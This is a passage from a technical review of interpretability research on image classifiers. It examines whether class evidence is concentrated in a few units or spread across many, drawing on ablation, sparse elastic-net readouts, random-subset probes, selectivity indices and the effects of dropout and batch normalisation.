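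The result for the remaining units is harder to compare with earlier ablations, because every class loses its top ten units at once. Suppose a photograph of a hen scores 10 for "hen" and 8 for the closest rival. The top ten units for "hen" supply 4 of its 10 points, and the rival's top ten supply 3 of its 8.

| Top-ten units removed | Score for "hen" | Score for the rival | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
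| None | 10 | 8 | Hen |
| Those for hens | 6 | 8 | Rival |
| Those for both classes | 6 | 5 | Hen |

The same ten units are necessary in the second row but dispensable in the third. So the 55.2% is compatible with the collapse in recognition of ski resorts in VGG-16, where the rival classes kept nearly all their important units. It is also compatible with the results of Melander and colleagues, who badly damaged recognition of single classes in ResNet-50 itself by removing a few units selected for each.

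### How an elastic net selects about 20 units per class

Wong and colleagues then gave the same network a different readout. They froze all the earlier layers, recorded the 2,048 activations for each training image, and rescaled every unit to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On these activations they trained a linear classifier with an elastic net, a method that penalises the classifier for its weights. It minimises

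loss + λ [α Σ|wᵢ| + ½(1 − α) Σwᵢ²]

where the loss measures how badly the classifier predicts the labels, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts.

The first part of the penalty, the sum of absolute weights, drives many weights to exactly zero. Lowering a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces this sum as much as lowering one from 1.02 to 1.01, so even a tiny weight stays nonzero only if it improves the fit enough to offset its penalty. With squared weights, the reduction shrinks as the weight does, so weights become small but rarely reach zero.

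The absolute penalty also removes redundancy from the readout, because a unit gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough beyond what the other units provide. If two units carry almost the same information about hens, the second adds little and usually gets a weight of zero.

The squared part of the penalty counteracts this when units are nearly identical. If two units are exact copies, weights of 1 and 0 have the same sum of absolute values as two weights of 0.5, but their squares sum to 1 instead of 0.5, so the elastic net penalty is lower when the units share the weight. The squared part has little influence here because the default α in the released code is 0.99.

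Wong and colleagues trained readouts for 100 values of λ, from a penalty strong enough to set every weight to zero down to a thousandth of that strength. They chose the sparsest readout whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best. An accurate ImageNet readout needs only about 20 units per class, or 1% of the layer.

The comparison figure of 74.0% may not come from ResNet-50's original readout. In the code released for Wong and Santurkar's *Improving Deep Network Debuggability via Sparse Decision Layers* (2021), "dense" refers to the least-penalised readout in the series, which was fitted after the original. If the published figures follow the code, the original readout might divide its accuracy between the two groups somewhat differently.

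### The same units with two readouts

The table gives accuracy in percent for the dense and sparse readouts of five networks. Places-10 is a set of ten kinds of scene, such as volcanoes and laundromats. "Adversarial" means the network was trained on images altered slightly to fool it. The wide network has more units in its inner layers, but its last layer also has 2,048.

| Network and task | Dense, all | Dense, top 10 | Dense, rest | Sparse, all | Sparse, top 10 | Sparse, rest |
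|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.07 | 72.42 | 48.75 | 73.48 | 73.45 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial ResNet-50, ImageNet | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |
| ResNet-50, Places-10 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Adversarial ResNet-50, Places-10 | 80.20 | 76.10 | 76.40 | 77.80 | 76.60 | 40.20 |

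In the first row, the sparse readout loses 1.8 points of accuracy and becomes far more concentrated. Its top ten units preserve 97% of its accuracy, compared with 79% for the dense readout. Without the top ten units, the sparse readout falls to 10.8%, while the dense readout still reaches 55.2%.

The two figures for "rest" describe different units, though. The dense readout's figure comes from 2,038 units. The sparse readout gives all but about ten of those a weight of zero, so its 10.8% comes from the ten or so weakest units it still uses. In the standard Places-10 network, the sparse readout is equally accurate with all its units and with only the top ten, and it is exactly at chance with the rest. Presumably no class there uses more than ten units, so removing the top ten leaves none.

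Wong and colleagues describe the top units of the sparse readout as "both necessary, and to a large extent sufficient". That is right for the sparse readout, but it can't be applied to the dense one. Both readouts use the same 2,048 activations for each image. The dense readout shows that the units outside the top ten contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs, but the sparse readout uses almost none of that information.

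So finding a small set of units that is enough to recognise a class doesn't show that the network relies on that set. An elastic net will find such a set in a redundant layer because it is designed to discard duplicates. To learn what the original network relies on, researchers have to keep its readout unchanged.

Annotators had noticed that a unit the network used for "ballplayer" responded to chain-link fences. When Wong and colleagues pasted such fences into photographs of other things, the sparse readout consistently predicted "ballplayer", but the dense readout's prediction changed only in some cases. The fence unit can determine the prediction when a readout uses few other units, but the dense readout uses many more, which can outweigh it.

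The sparse readout's mistakes also often depend on a single unit. For over 30% of the ImageNet photographs the readout misclassifies, setting one unit to zero corrects the prediction.

Of the five networks, the adversarially trained ImageNet network has the least concentrated evidence. With the dense readout, its top ten units reach only 29.0% accuracy, less than the remaining units, and neither group reaches much more than half of the full accuracy. A sparse readout for this network also needed more units, about 39 per class on average.

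Wong and colleagues showed annotators computer-generated pictures of what five of a class's heavily weighted units in this network respond to, without naming the class. The annotators then guessed which of three photographs the network would rate as most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63% of the time for units from the sparse readout and 36% for units from the dense one, compared with 33% expected by chance. A few units therefore summarise a class poorly when the readout doesn't depend mainly on them.

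On Places-10, the top ten units and the remaining units are each nearly enough to recognise the class on their own. The standard network loses 2.1 points without its top ten and does slightly better with only those ten. Telling apart ten classes such as volcanoes and laundromats takes much less evidence than telling apart 1,000 classes that include closely related dog breeds. Redundancy therefore depends on the task as well as the layer.

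### Five units per class

Norrenbrock and colleagues reduced the number of units to an average of five per class. They also used an elastic net on ResNet-50, but then fine-tuned the rest of the network, continuing its training with the sparse readout held in place. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, where the ordinary readout reached 76.1%.

| Units available to all classes | Units per class | Original units | After fine-tuning |
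|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5 | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 44.8% | 72.8% |

(In their comparison with the unmodified method of Wong and colleagues, five units per class gave 58.0%.)

Five of the original units per class preserve about four fifths of the accuracy, which is more than one would expect if each class depended on hundreds of units that each do little alone. But the 14-point loss in accuracy shows that the ordinary layer holds useful evidence that five units per class can't supply.

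Fine-tuning recovers those 14 points by changing the units. This is good evidence that ResNet-50 can recognise 1,000 classes from about five units per class. It doesn't show much about how many units an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on, because the network had to be fine-tuned to put the evidence in units that the sparse readout could use.

In the network with 50 units, a few units carry most of the evidence for each class, but the classes share many of these units. Counting them separately for each class gives a total of 5,000, so each of the 50 units serves 100 classes on average.

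After fine-tuning, ResNet-50 with five units per class came within 0.1 to 0.4 points of the ordinary readout's accuracy on four datasets of closely related classes, such as bird species and car models. The network had also trained with an extra loss term that encourages units to respond to different parts of the image, because five units that all detect the same wing supply little more evidence than one. Accuracy barely changed with the number of units per class until there were fewer than five.

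### A random fifth of the layer

In all these tests, researchers or an algorithm chose the units. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) instead drew units at random from the last layer before the readout in networks already trained on ImageNet. They then trained a linear probe on those units for a new task. For CIFAR-10, a probe on a random 20% of ResNet-50's units (about 410) came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on all 2,048.

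To compare networks, they defined a measure of redundancy:

DR = 1 − f/n

Here n is the number of units in the layer, and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen units that, on average, reaches a fraction δ of the full layer's accuracy. With δ = 0.9, a value of 0.90 means that a random tenth of the layer reaches, on average, 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

That standard is fairly generous, since a probe that falls from 90% to 81% accuracy still meets it even though its errors have nearly doubled. Nanda and colleagues couldn't test every subset, so they tried a limited number of sizes and drew five random subsets of each.

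The table gives DR for four convolutional networks, with the corresponding number of units in brackets. The pets dataset has 37 breeds of cat and dog, and Flowers has 102 kinds of flower.

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | Pets | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 (102) | 0.90 (51) | 0.50 (256) | 0.50 (256) |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 (205) | 0.90 (205) | 0.50 (1,024) | 0.20 (1,638) |
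| Wide ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.95 (102) | 0.95 (102) | 0.80 (410) | 0.50 (1,024) |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 0.95 (205) | 0.95 (205) | 0.80 (819) | 0.80 (819) |

ResNet-50 can lose 90% of its units on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on Flowers, so how redundant the same layer looks depends on what the probe has to recognise. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units, which fits the results for CIFAR-100 and Flowers. The pets task may need few units partly because ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds, which the network has already learned to separate.

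DR varies between networks partly because their layers differ in width. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 has a higher DR than ResNet-18 (0.95 compared with 0.80), even though it needs about twice as many units (about 205 compared with 102). Its DR is higher because its layer is eight times as wide.

Nanda and colleagues tested width more directly by training versions of ResNet-50 with narrower last layers. The redundancy gradually disappeared as the layer got narrower. When the layer had only eight units, a probe needed more than 90% of them to come close to full accuracy, which in practice means all eight. They conclude that a layer has this kind of redundancy only if it is wide enough.

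### Why random samples work

Two random samples of units from the same layer of ResNet-50 contain much the same information. Nanda and colleagues compared such samples using centred kernel alignment, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when images that produce similar activations in one sample also do so in the other. Two random samples, each containing a fifth of the layer's units, scored about 0.8.

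They also compared k random units with the first k principal components, the directions along which the layer's activations vary most. The components did better for small samples, but above about 20% of the layer the two were nearly equal. This suggests that a large enough random sample captures most of the important variation. (It doesn't prove that no other k dimensions could do better, because the directions with the most variation needn't be the best for recognising a class.)

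A random sample of units can recognise a class even if the units aren't copies of one another. Suppose every unit responds more to hens than to other images, by half the standard deviation of its random variation, and this variation is independent from unit to unit. Adding the responses of k units multiplies the average difference between hens and other images by k, but multiplies the standard deviation of the random variation by only √k. The balanced accuracy is then Φ(√k/4), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Sixteen units give 84%, 64 give 98% and 100 give 99.4%.

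In such a layer, a readout that weights all 2,048 units equally uses fully distributed evidence, but any 64 of them would do almost as well. Real units share much of their variation, so adding units helps less than this calculation implies.

A random sample can also succeed when the evidence is fairly concentrated. If a class has ten important units, a random fifth of the layer contains two of them on average and misses all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With 20 important units, it misses them all about 1% of the time. But if a class depended on a single irreplaceable unit, the sample would miss it 80% of the time. So the success of random samples is evidence against grandmother cells for most classes, but much weaker evidence against sets of ten or twenty units, because the sampled members of each set can still contribute.

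Deliberately removing the important units is a harsher test than keeping a random sample, because it leaves none of them. The VGG-16 removal results and the random-sample results are therefore compatible, even if we ignore the difference in readouts.

### What the retrained probes can show

Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe for every subset. These probes could use information that the original readout did not use, as could the classifiers that Agrawal and colleagues retrained on AlexNet units.

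Ghorbani and Zou found that removing random filters from Inception-v3 without retraining can do far more damage. But they removed filters from every layer, so we can't tell from this comparison how much a new probe alone would have helped.

The tasks in the table are also new to the network. ResNet-50's own readout has no score for CIFAR-10's classes, so no existing set of units determines such a score. A successful probe shows that the information is available across many units, but not whether the network uses all of them for its own ImageNet classes.

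Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet itself and found that a small random subset of units still worked well. This removes the objection that the classes were unfamiliar or too easy. But they again trained new probes, so this result also shows only what a readout could use.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 still worked with even smaller random samples of units than the standard one did on all four new tasks. This fits its poor performance with only the top ten units in the experiment by Wong and colleagues. If the evidence is spread over many units, the top ten should hold too little of it to classify well, while a random sample of a few hundred should hold enough.

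### The classes that lose most

With a random subset of units, accuracy differs widely between classes, which the average does not show. Nanda and colleagues measured these differences with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if every class has the same accuracy and approaches 1 if a few classes account for nearly all the accuracy. In every network and task they examined, the coefficient rose as they removed units. Accuracy was fairly even across classes with the full layer, and most of the accuracy lost by removing units was in a few classes.

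Some classes may depend on a small number of units that the sample missed. But a class that the probe could barely separate from a similar one would also lose accuracy first, even if its evidence was spread evenly over the layer. With very few units left, the probes gave most images the same few labels, which lowers accuracy on all the other classes however their evidence was arranged. Drawing many random subsets and checking whether a class fails only when particular units are missing would help distinguish these explanations.

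## Are the units most selective for a class the ones its score depends on?

Ablating every unit is slow because each ablation requires another run over the images. Recording which units respond most strongly to each class takes a single run, and finding the largest weights takes none. Researchers have often used these faster measures to choose which units to study. Since 2018 they have disagreed about whether the measures identify the units that a class's score depends on.

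### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience. They averaged each unit's activation over all positions in its feature map, and then over all the images of each class. The index compares the class that excites the unit most with all the others:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean response to its preferred class and μ_rest is its mean response to the remaining classes. A unit with a mean response of 3 to hens and 1 to all other classes has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

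The index doesn't account for the size of a unit's responses or its weight in the readout, which together determine the unit's effect on the class score. The table shows four units in a layer with a linear readout, where each unit contributes its weight times its activation to the score.

| Unit | Mean response to hens | Mean response to other classes | Selectivity index | Weight for "hen" | Mean contribution to the hen score on hens |
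|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −3 |

Units A, B and D are equally selective, but one adds 6 to the score, one adds almost nothing and one subtracts 3. Unit C is perfectly selective but contributes a tenth as much as A. So the formula doesn't guarantee that more selective units matter more. If they do, it is because of how networks learn.

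An index close to 1 also doesn't mean that a unit responds to only one class. Suppose a unit has a mean response of 3 to each of ten dog breeds and 0 to the other 990 ImageNet classes. Leaving out any one of those breeds, its mean response to the remaining 999 classes is 0.027, which gives an index of 0.98.

### Selectivity and the loss over all classes

Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity index with the rise in test loss (the average penalty for giving the correct class a low probability) after they set the unit to zero. In a small, non-convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In ResNet-50, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They concluded that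 selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and suggested that highly selective units may even be harmful. They got similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately and found that the −0.428 came mostly from early layers, with no relationship in later ones. Combining the layers may also have exaggerated the correlation, because selectivity rose with depth in these networks while ablation did more damage in early layers. The combined correlation could therefore be negative even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer.

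The result may also be specific to class selectivity. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a study in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones.

### The largest loss in a single class

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison in the AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They confirmed that more selective units cause less damage to overall accuracy. But when they looked only at the class that lost the most accuracy, the relationship reversed, and more selective units caused larger losses. Barrett and colleagues give this second correlation as about −0.22. (The minus sign means the opposite of the one in −0.428, because here a loss of accuracy counts as a negative number.)

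The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over classes. If removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 50 points on one class and has no effect on the other 364, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. Removing a general-purpose unit that lowers accuracy by 1 point on every class reduces overall accuracy by 1 point, about seven times as much. Units that contribute to many classes therefore rank higher by overall accuracy, and these tend to have low selectivity. The unit for beds would rank low, even though removing it sharply reduced accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms.

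Leavitt and Morcos point out that gains in other classes can further hide the damage. For example, removing a unit that raises the hen score may correct the labels of some duck photographs that the network had classified as hens.

Averaging is a weaker explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. With only ten classes, a 50-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, which would be hard to miss. But Morcos and colleagues measured only the drop in accuracy over all classes, so it is still unclear whether selective late units in that network were important for single classes.

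Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, call the correlation between selectivity and the largest single-class loss "significant but relatively weak". This is more accurate than Zhou and colleagues' description of it as particularly strong. If selectivity and damage followed a joint normal distribution with this correlation, about 5 of the 26 most selective units in a layer of 256 would be among the 26 most damaging, compared with 2 or 3 by chance. Barrett and colleagues also note that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant.

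Selectivity is more useful for guessing which class depends most on a given unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the conv5 units of three AlexNets to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class removing the unit would hurt most. On units from two other AlexNets, it was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among the 365 classes. A version that instead used how well each unit matched nameable concepts was right 38.7% of the time. The difference is only three of the 512 test units, so neither measure is clearly better.

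The classifier was wrong for about six units in ten. It had only 768 units to learn from, about two per class, so more training data might improve it. Another reason for the errors may be that many units contribute to several related classes, and the class that activates a unit most isn't always the one with the fewest other units that can make up for its loss.

Redundancy could also weaken the correlation. A selective unit appears unimportant when removed alone if another unit can take its place. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos cite a study that found no benefit from selectivity when single units were removed, but a mild benefit when several were removed at once.

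Leavitt and Morcos nevertheless suspect that focusing on class selectivity is misleading, mainly because networks trained to be less selective can work just as well. This is good evidence that a network can do without selective units, but much weaker evidence about an ordinary network, which may still depend on the selective units it has learned.

Zhou and colleagues compared single units with random mixtures of units, which are unlikely to be very selective for anything. Leavitt and Morcos propose a stricter test, which compares selective units with mixtures chosen to be selective for the same feature. If removing the mixtures did more damage than removing the single units, the network would depend more on selectivity spread across units than on selectivity within single ones.

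### Active units that lower the score

Unit D in the table responds strongly to hens but lowers the hen score. Measures based on activation can't distinguish it from unit A, so Melander and colleagues ranked units in ResNet-50 by their contribution to the highest class score. Unlike activations, these contributions can be negative.

In the early layers, units with large positive contributions in some parts of the image tended to have large negative contributions in others. This link weakened with depth, so units in later layers more often had mainly positive or mainly negative contributions.

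To test whether the distinction between activations and contributions matters, Melander and colleagues also ran their grouping method on activations and repeated the removal tests. They could eliminate recognition of the target class by removing fewer units when the groups were based on contributions. In one example, they removed units selected for dogs in general from late blocks of ResNet-50. The network could no longer classify dogs, but its accuracy on other classes was largely unaffected. With only the selected units left, it could classify dogs and almost nothing else.

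In this convolutional network, activation is a worse guide than contribution to which units a class's score depends on, but it is still of some use. These removal tests provide little evidence about suppressive units, because Melander and colleagues formed their groups using only positive contributions.

The best evidence for units that respond to a class and suppress it comes from a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. In its deeper half, removing the features most active for a class did more damage to a random other class than to the class itself, even though activations became more closely correlated with the classes as depth increased. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these features represent a class while suppressing it, much as inhibitory neurons in the eye may both carry information about a visual feature and dampen the response to it.

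That interpretation is plausible, but the features could instead matter more for other classes than for the one that excites them. A rise in the target's score when they are removed would be more direct evidence of suppression. The test was also fairly small, with six trials per layer, ten target classes per trial and ten images per class.

### Units that lower a rival's score

A unit can also help the network recognize a class by lowering a competing class's score, without adding to the correct class's score. Suppose a photograph of a hen scores 10 for "hen" and 9 for "duck". One unit has an activation of 2, a weight of 0 for "hen" and a weight of −1 for "duck". Removing it leaves the hen score at 10 but raises the duck score to 11, so the network misclassifies the photograph as a duck. The unit's importance would show up in the hen probability or the accuracy on hens, but not in the hen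 score.

Whether such a unit "supports hens" or "suppresses ducks" is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Adding 1 to the unit's weight for every class changes all the scores equally, so it leaves every probability the same. The unit then has a weight of 1 for "hen" and 0 for "duck", and appears to support hens. Its contribution to the difference between the two scores is unaffected:

(w_hen − w_duck) × a = (0 − (−1)) × 2 = 2

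Melander and colleagues calculated contributions to the difference between the two highest class scores for each image in ResNet-50. In every layer they examined, these contributions were about as concentrated as contributions to the top score alone. Including the units that lower the second-highest score therefore doesn't make the evidence look much more distributed, although these may not be the same units that raise the top score.

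Some of the gains after ablation could also occur because the removed units had been lowering the scores of competing classes. When Kawamura and colleagues removed class-specific neurons from their audio model, accuracy on country and pop music rose. That would happen if those neurons had been lowering the scores for country and pop, or raising the scores of genres the model confused with them.

### Do large weights identify important units?

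Zhou and colleagues also tested the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights. It was the only measure they tried that predicted larger losses in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-hit class. Barrett and colleagues describe it as one of the best predictors of importance in research on pruning, which aims to shrink a network with little loss of accuracy.

Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with the L1 norm to argue that selectivity doesn't predict importance. They reasoned that if both measures predicted importance, the two should correlate, but they found no correlation on ImageNet and a negative one on CIFAR-10. This argument doesn't work, because two uncorrelated measures can each predict part of the same outcome. If importance were the sum of two uncorrelated quantities with equal variance, each would have a correlation of about 0.7 with it.

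Doubling a filter's weights and bias, and halving all the weights that later layers apply to its output, doubles the filter's L1 norm but leaves the network's predictions unchanged. If batch normalisation follows the filter, it cancels almost any change in the size of the filter's weights. So the norm can predict importance only if training happens to keep the filters on comparable scales. The norm is also a single number for each filter, so it can't show which classes depend on that filter.

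*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* examines the size of single weights, each one number within a filter, and calls them "neurons". All its results, including the permanent damage from removing a band around the top 0.1%, therefore concern connections and not whole units.

The overlap of just over 25% between the largest and the most important tenth of the weights on CIFAR-10 compares with 10% for two unrelated rankings, so size is informative, but only weakly. (The overlaps for smaller weights are hard to interpret. The paper's formula must average 1 over the ten bands, yet the highest value reported is about 0.25.)

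Large weights matter much more as a group than randomly chosen ones. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth lowered accuracy by 45.2 points, compared with 6.3 points for a random tenth. Multiplying the weights instead lowered accuracy by 74.4 and 5.1 points, respectively, but this comparison is less fair, according to the study, because multiplication changes large weights most.

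The study lists four limits:

- It measures the importance of single weights, which may differ from that of whole filters.
- Removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, so the importance ranking is more reliable in the small LeNet than in the ResNets.
- Removing the largest tenth of the weights also takes away much of the network's capacity, which may be part of the reason retraining fails.
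- The results have no variance estimates or significance tests, and the intact networks were only moderately accurate, particularly on Mini-ImageNet.

The second limit could explain much of the low overlap. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the CIFAR-10 test set here had 6,000 images, so very many weights must tie in the importance ranking. These ties would push the overlap towards the 10% expected by chance.

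### Which cheap measure can replace ablation?

The readout from the last layer of ResNet-50 is linear, so zeroing a unit lowers a class's score by exactly the unit's weight for that class times its activation. Activation and weight are each only one factor in this product, and selectivity omits both the weight and the scale of the activation. To predict effects on accuracy, the product should use the difference between the unit's weights for the class and for its rival.

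In earlier layers, one can estimate a unit's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the activation. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every unit, whereas ablation takes an extra run per unit. Melander and colleagues computed these estimates for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 on 50,000 images in 1.3 hours on one graphics processor. Integrated gradients with ten steps per image took 4.1 hours.

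Integrated gradients is worth the extra time when the score has reached a ceiling. In case C of the ten-unit layer, each unit could add 2, but the score can't exceed 10. When all the units are fully active, a small change in any one of them has no effect, so the gradients are zero and the quick method gives each unit a contribution of 0. Integrated gradients starts with all the units at zero and raises them together. The score rises until they are half active, and each unit gets a contribution of 1. Each unit's Shapley value is also 1, but ablating a single unit gives 0. Integrated gradients can find redundant units that single ablations miss, but it can't show how many of them could be removed without lowering the score.

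Selectivity is a reasonable way to choose which classes to test after removing a unit, but a poor way to rank units by importance. The L1 norm is useful for finding filters to prune when the goal is to preserve overall accuracy. Contributions are the best low-compute measure for shortlisting the units that one class may depend on, but researchers still have to remove the shortlisted units together to find out whether the class depends on them.

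## What makes a network concentrate or spread its class evidence?

Training partly determines how many units a class depends on. Two of Gong and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks differed only in that one was trained with an extra penalty, and weakening 5% of the filters made only one of them forget a class. Several common training choices also change how units share the evidence for a class, but that evidence need not correspond to individual units.

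### Units and other directions

A layer of 256 units represents each position in an image with 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Any other set of 256 perpendicular axes would describe the same point equally well. Each new axis can be a weighted mixture of units, so the evidence for a class could lie along a single direction and still involve every unit.

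Zhou and colleagues used random rotations to compare removing a real unit with removing a random mixture of units. In both AlexNet's conv5 layer and the last block of a ResNet-18, removing a real unit did more damage to the worst-hit class. It also reduced accuracy over all classes more, but the difference was so small that they magnified the graph's scale a thousandfold to show it.

A linear readout shows what the rotation does. Removing a direction v of length 1 lowers the class score by

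(w · v)(a · v)

where w is the list of the class's weights, a is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these losses always add up to w · a, the score itself. So a rotation changes only how the directions divide that total. Suppose one unit out of 256 supplies the whole of a score of 10. After a random rotation, the average direction supplies 0.04 and the largest typically about 0.35.

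A random rotation would hide even a grandmother cell. The test shows that the evidence for a class has a special relation to the units. Otherwise, the units would already behave like random directions, and rotating them would make no difference.

But the test can't show that units are the best directions, because random directions are weak competitors. With a linear readout, one direction always carries the entire class score, and it is the direction of w. Removing it changes the activations to

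a − ((w · a)/(w · w)) w

which have a score of w · a − w · a = 0. This works even in case B of the ten-unit layer, where all ten units contribute equally. The same evidence can thus be fully distributed over units and fully concentrated in one mixture of them, so a claim that it is concentrated has to specify the axes.

Units probably differ from random directions because the network sets negative values to zero in each unit separately. Rotating the axes before this step would change the result.

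### Dropout

Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units for each batch of images. The scene-recognition AlexNet already used dropout in the two layers after conv5. Zhou and colleagues added it to conv5 too, switching off half of the feature maps at a time. Accuracy was 2% lower, but removing any single conv5 unit reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class by much less than before. Far fewer units matched concepts that people can name.

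The ten-unit layer shows why dropout favours distributed evidence. Suppose training drops each unit half the time and doubles the contributions of the rest, which keeps the class's average score at 10. Suppose also that the best rival class's score stays at 5.5. In case A, where two units supply 8 of the 10 points, the class loses whenever both are missing, which happens 25% of the time. In case B, it loses only when at least eight of the ten units are missing, which happens about 5% of the time. Training can therefore reduce the network's errors by moving from case A towards case B.

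Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can also guard against dropout by copying the evidence into several units, and that training then encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. Removing one copy would do little damage, as in case C, while removing all of them would do as much as removing a single unit that held the same evidence. Zhou and colleagues conclude that dropout scatters class information across all the units, but they removed only one unit at a time from the network trained with dropout, which can't distinguish scattering from copying. Repeating their greedy removal of several units on that network would help to distinguish the two.

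Morcos and colleagues tested the copying argument on small, non-convolutional networks that recognise handwritten digits, with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units passed the dropout rate. After that, they were much more sensitive to further removals than networks trained on correct labels. The dropout rate made little difference to the robustness of networks trained on correct labels. The pattern that copying predicts therefore appeared mainly in networks that had to memorise.

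Ghorbani and Zou compared two versions of SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network with 2,976 filters, trained to classify faces as male or female. One of them dropped half of its filters at random throughout training. Its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 98.0% for the other. Its filters had Shapley values closer to zero, and it withstood the removal of high-value filters better. It also tolerated losing almost half of its filters when the least valuable went first. Yet removing the 30 most valuable filters, about 1% of the total, still destroyed its performance. Dropout made the network less dependent on a few filters, but it didn't remove the dependence. (With only two classes, a filter that separates them serves both, so this experiment can't show whether dropout changes how far classes share filters.)

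Dropout in one layer can also affect another. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to conv5, removing single units from conv4 did more damage to the worst-hit classes, which they describe as compensation. Measuring conv5 alone would suggest that the network had become less dependent on single units, the opposite of what measuring conv4 alone would suggest.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. Zhou and colleagues added it to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. Accuracy stayed about the same, and removing a single unit did less damage to the worst-hit class in every layer. In conv5, dropout had a stronger effect.

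Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation. The networks with batch normalisation kept their accuracy much better as the researchers removed more and more feature maps in random order. Units in these networks were less selective for single classes but had higher mutual information with the class labels. Batch normalisation therefore seems to favour units that carry some information about several classes over units devoted to one.

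Neither study establishes why. Batch normalisation may make it harder for a unit to output zero on most images. At the start of training, the normalised values average zero, so roughly half of them are positive and the rest are set to zero. To respond to only one class, the unit has to learn a strongly negative shift.

The original AlexNet has no batch normalisation, while ResNets use it throughout, so some of the differences between their results may come from batch normalisation rather than from depth or the readout.

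### Training for or against class selectivity

Dropout and batch normalisation change many things at once. Leavitt and Morcos instead put the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's response to its preferred class with its response to the rest, directly into the loss that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. Selectivity is averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't dominate the mean. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it.

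They applied this to a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, and to two networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained each network 20 times per setting. The table shows the results of lowering selectivity.

| Network | Selectivity divided by | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 (0.35 to 0.22) | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 (0.35 to 0.12) | no significant change |
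| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 | fell by about 2% |
| VGG-16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 5 | fell by 0.5% |
| VGG-16 variant, CIFAR-10 | 10 | fell by about 1% |

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet-18, even the smallest increase tested caused a significant loss, and the largest reduced accuracy to about 25%. Most units still responded to at least 80% of the images after accuracy had begun to fall, so the loss didn't occur because units stopped responding.

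These experiments are strong evidence that a network can classify well without very selective units, but weaker evidence about how many units each class depends on, because Leavitt and Morcos didn't measure how removing units from the retrained networks affected individual classes. A unit with a mean response of 1.2 to hens and 1 to everything else has a selectivity index of only 0.09. If its responses vary little within a class, a readout that gives it a large weight could still recognise hens almost entirely from that unit.

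A network could also lower the index without changing the evidence. A unit with a mean response of 3 to hens and 1 to other classes has an index of 0.5. Adding 10 to both means lowers the index to 0.08, but the difference between them is still 2, and the next layer can subtract the extra 10. The network could instead move the selectivity into combinations of units, which the index doesn't measure.

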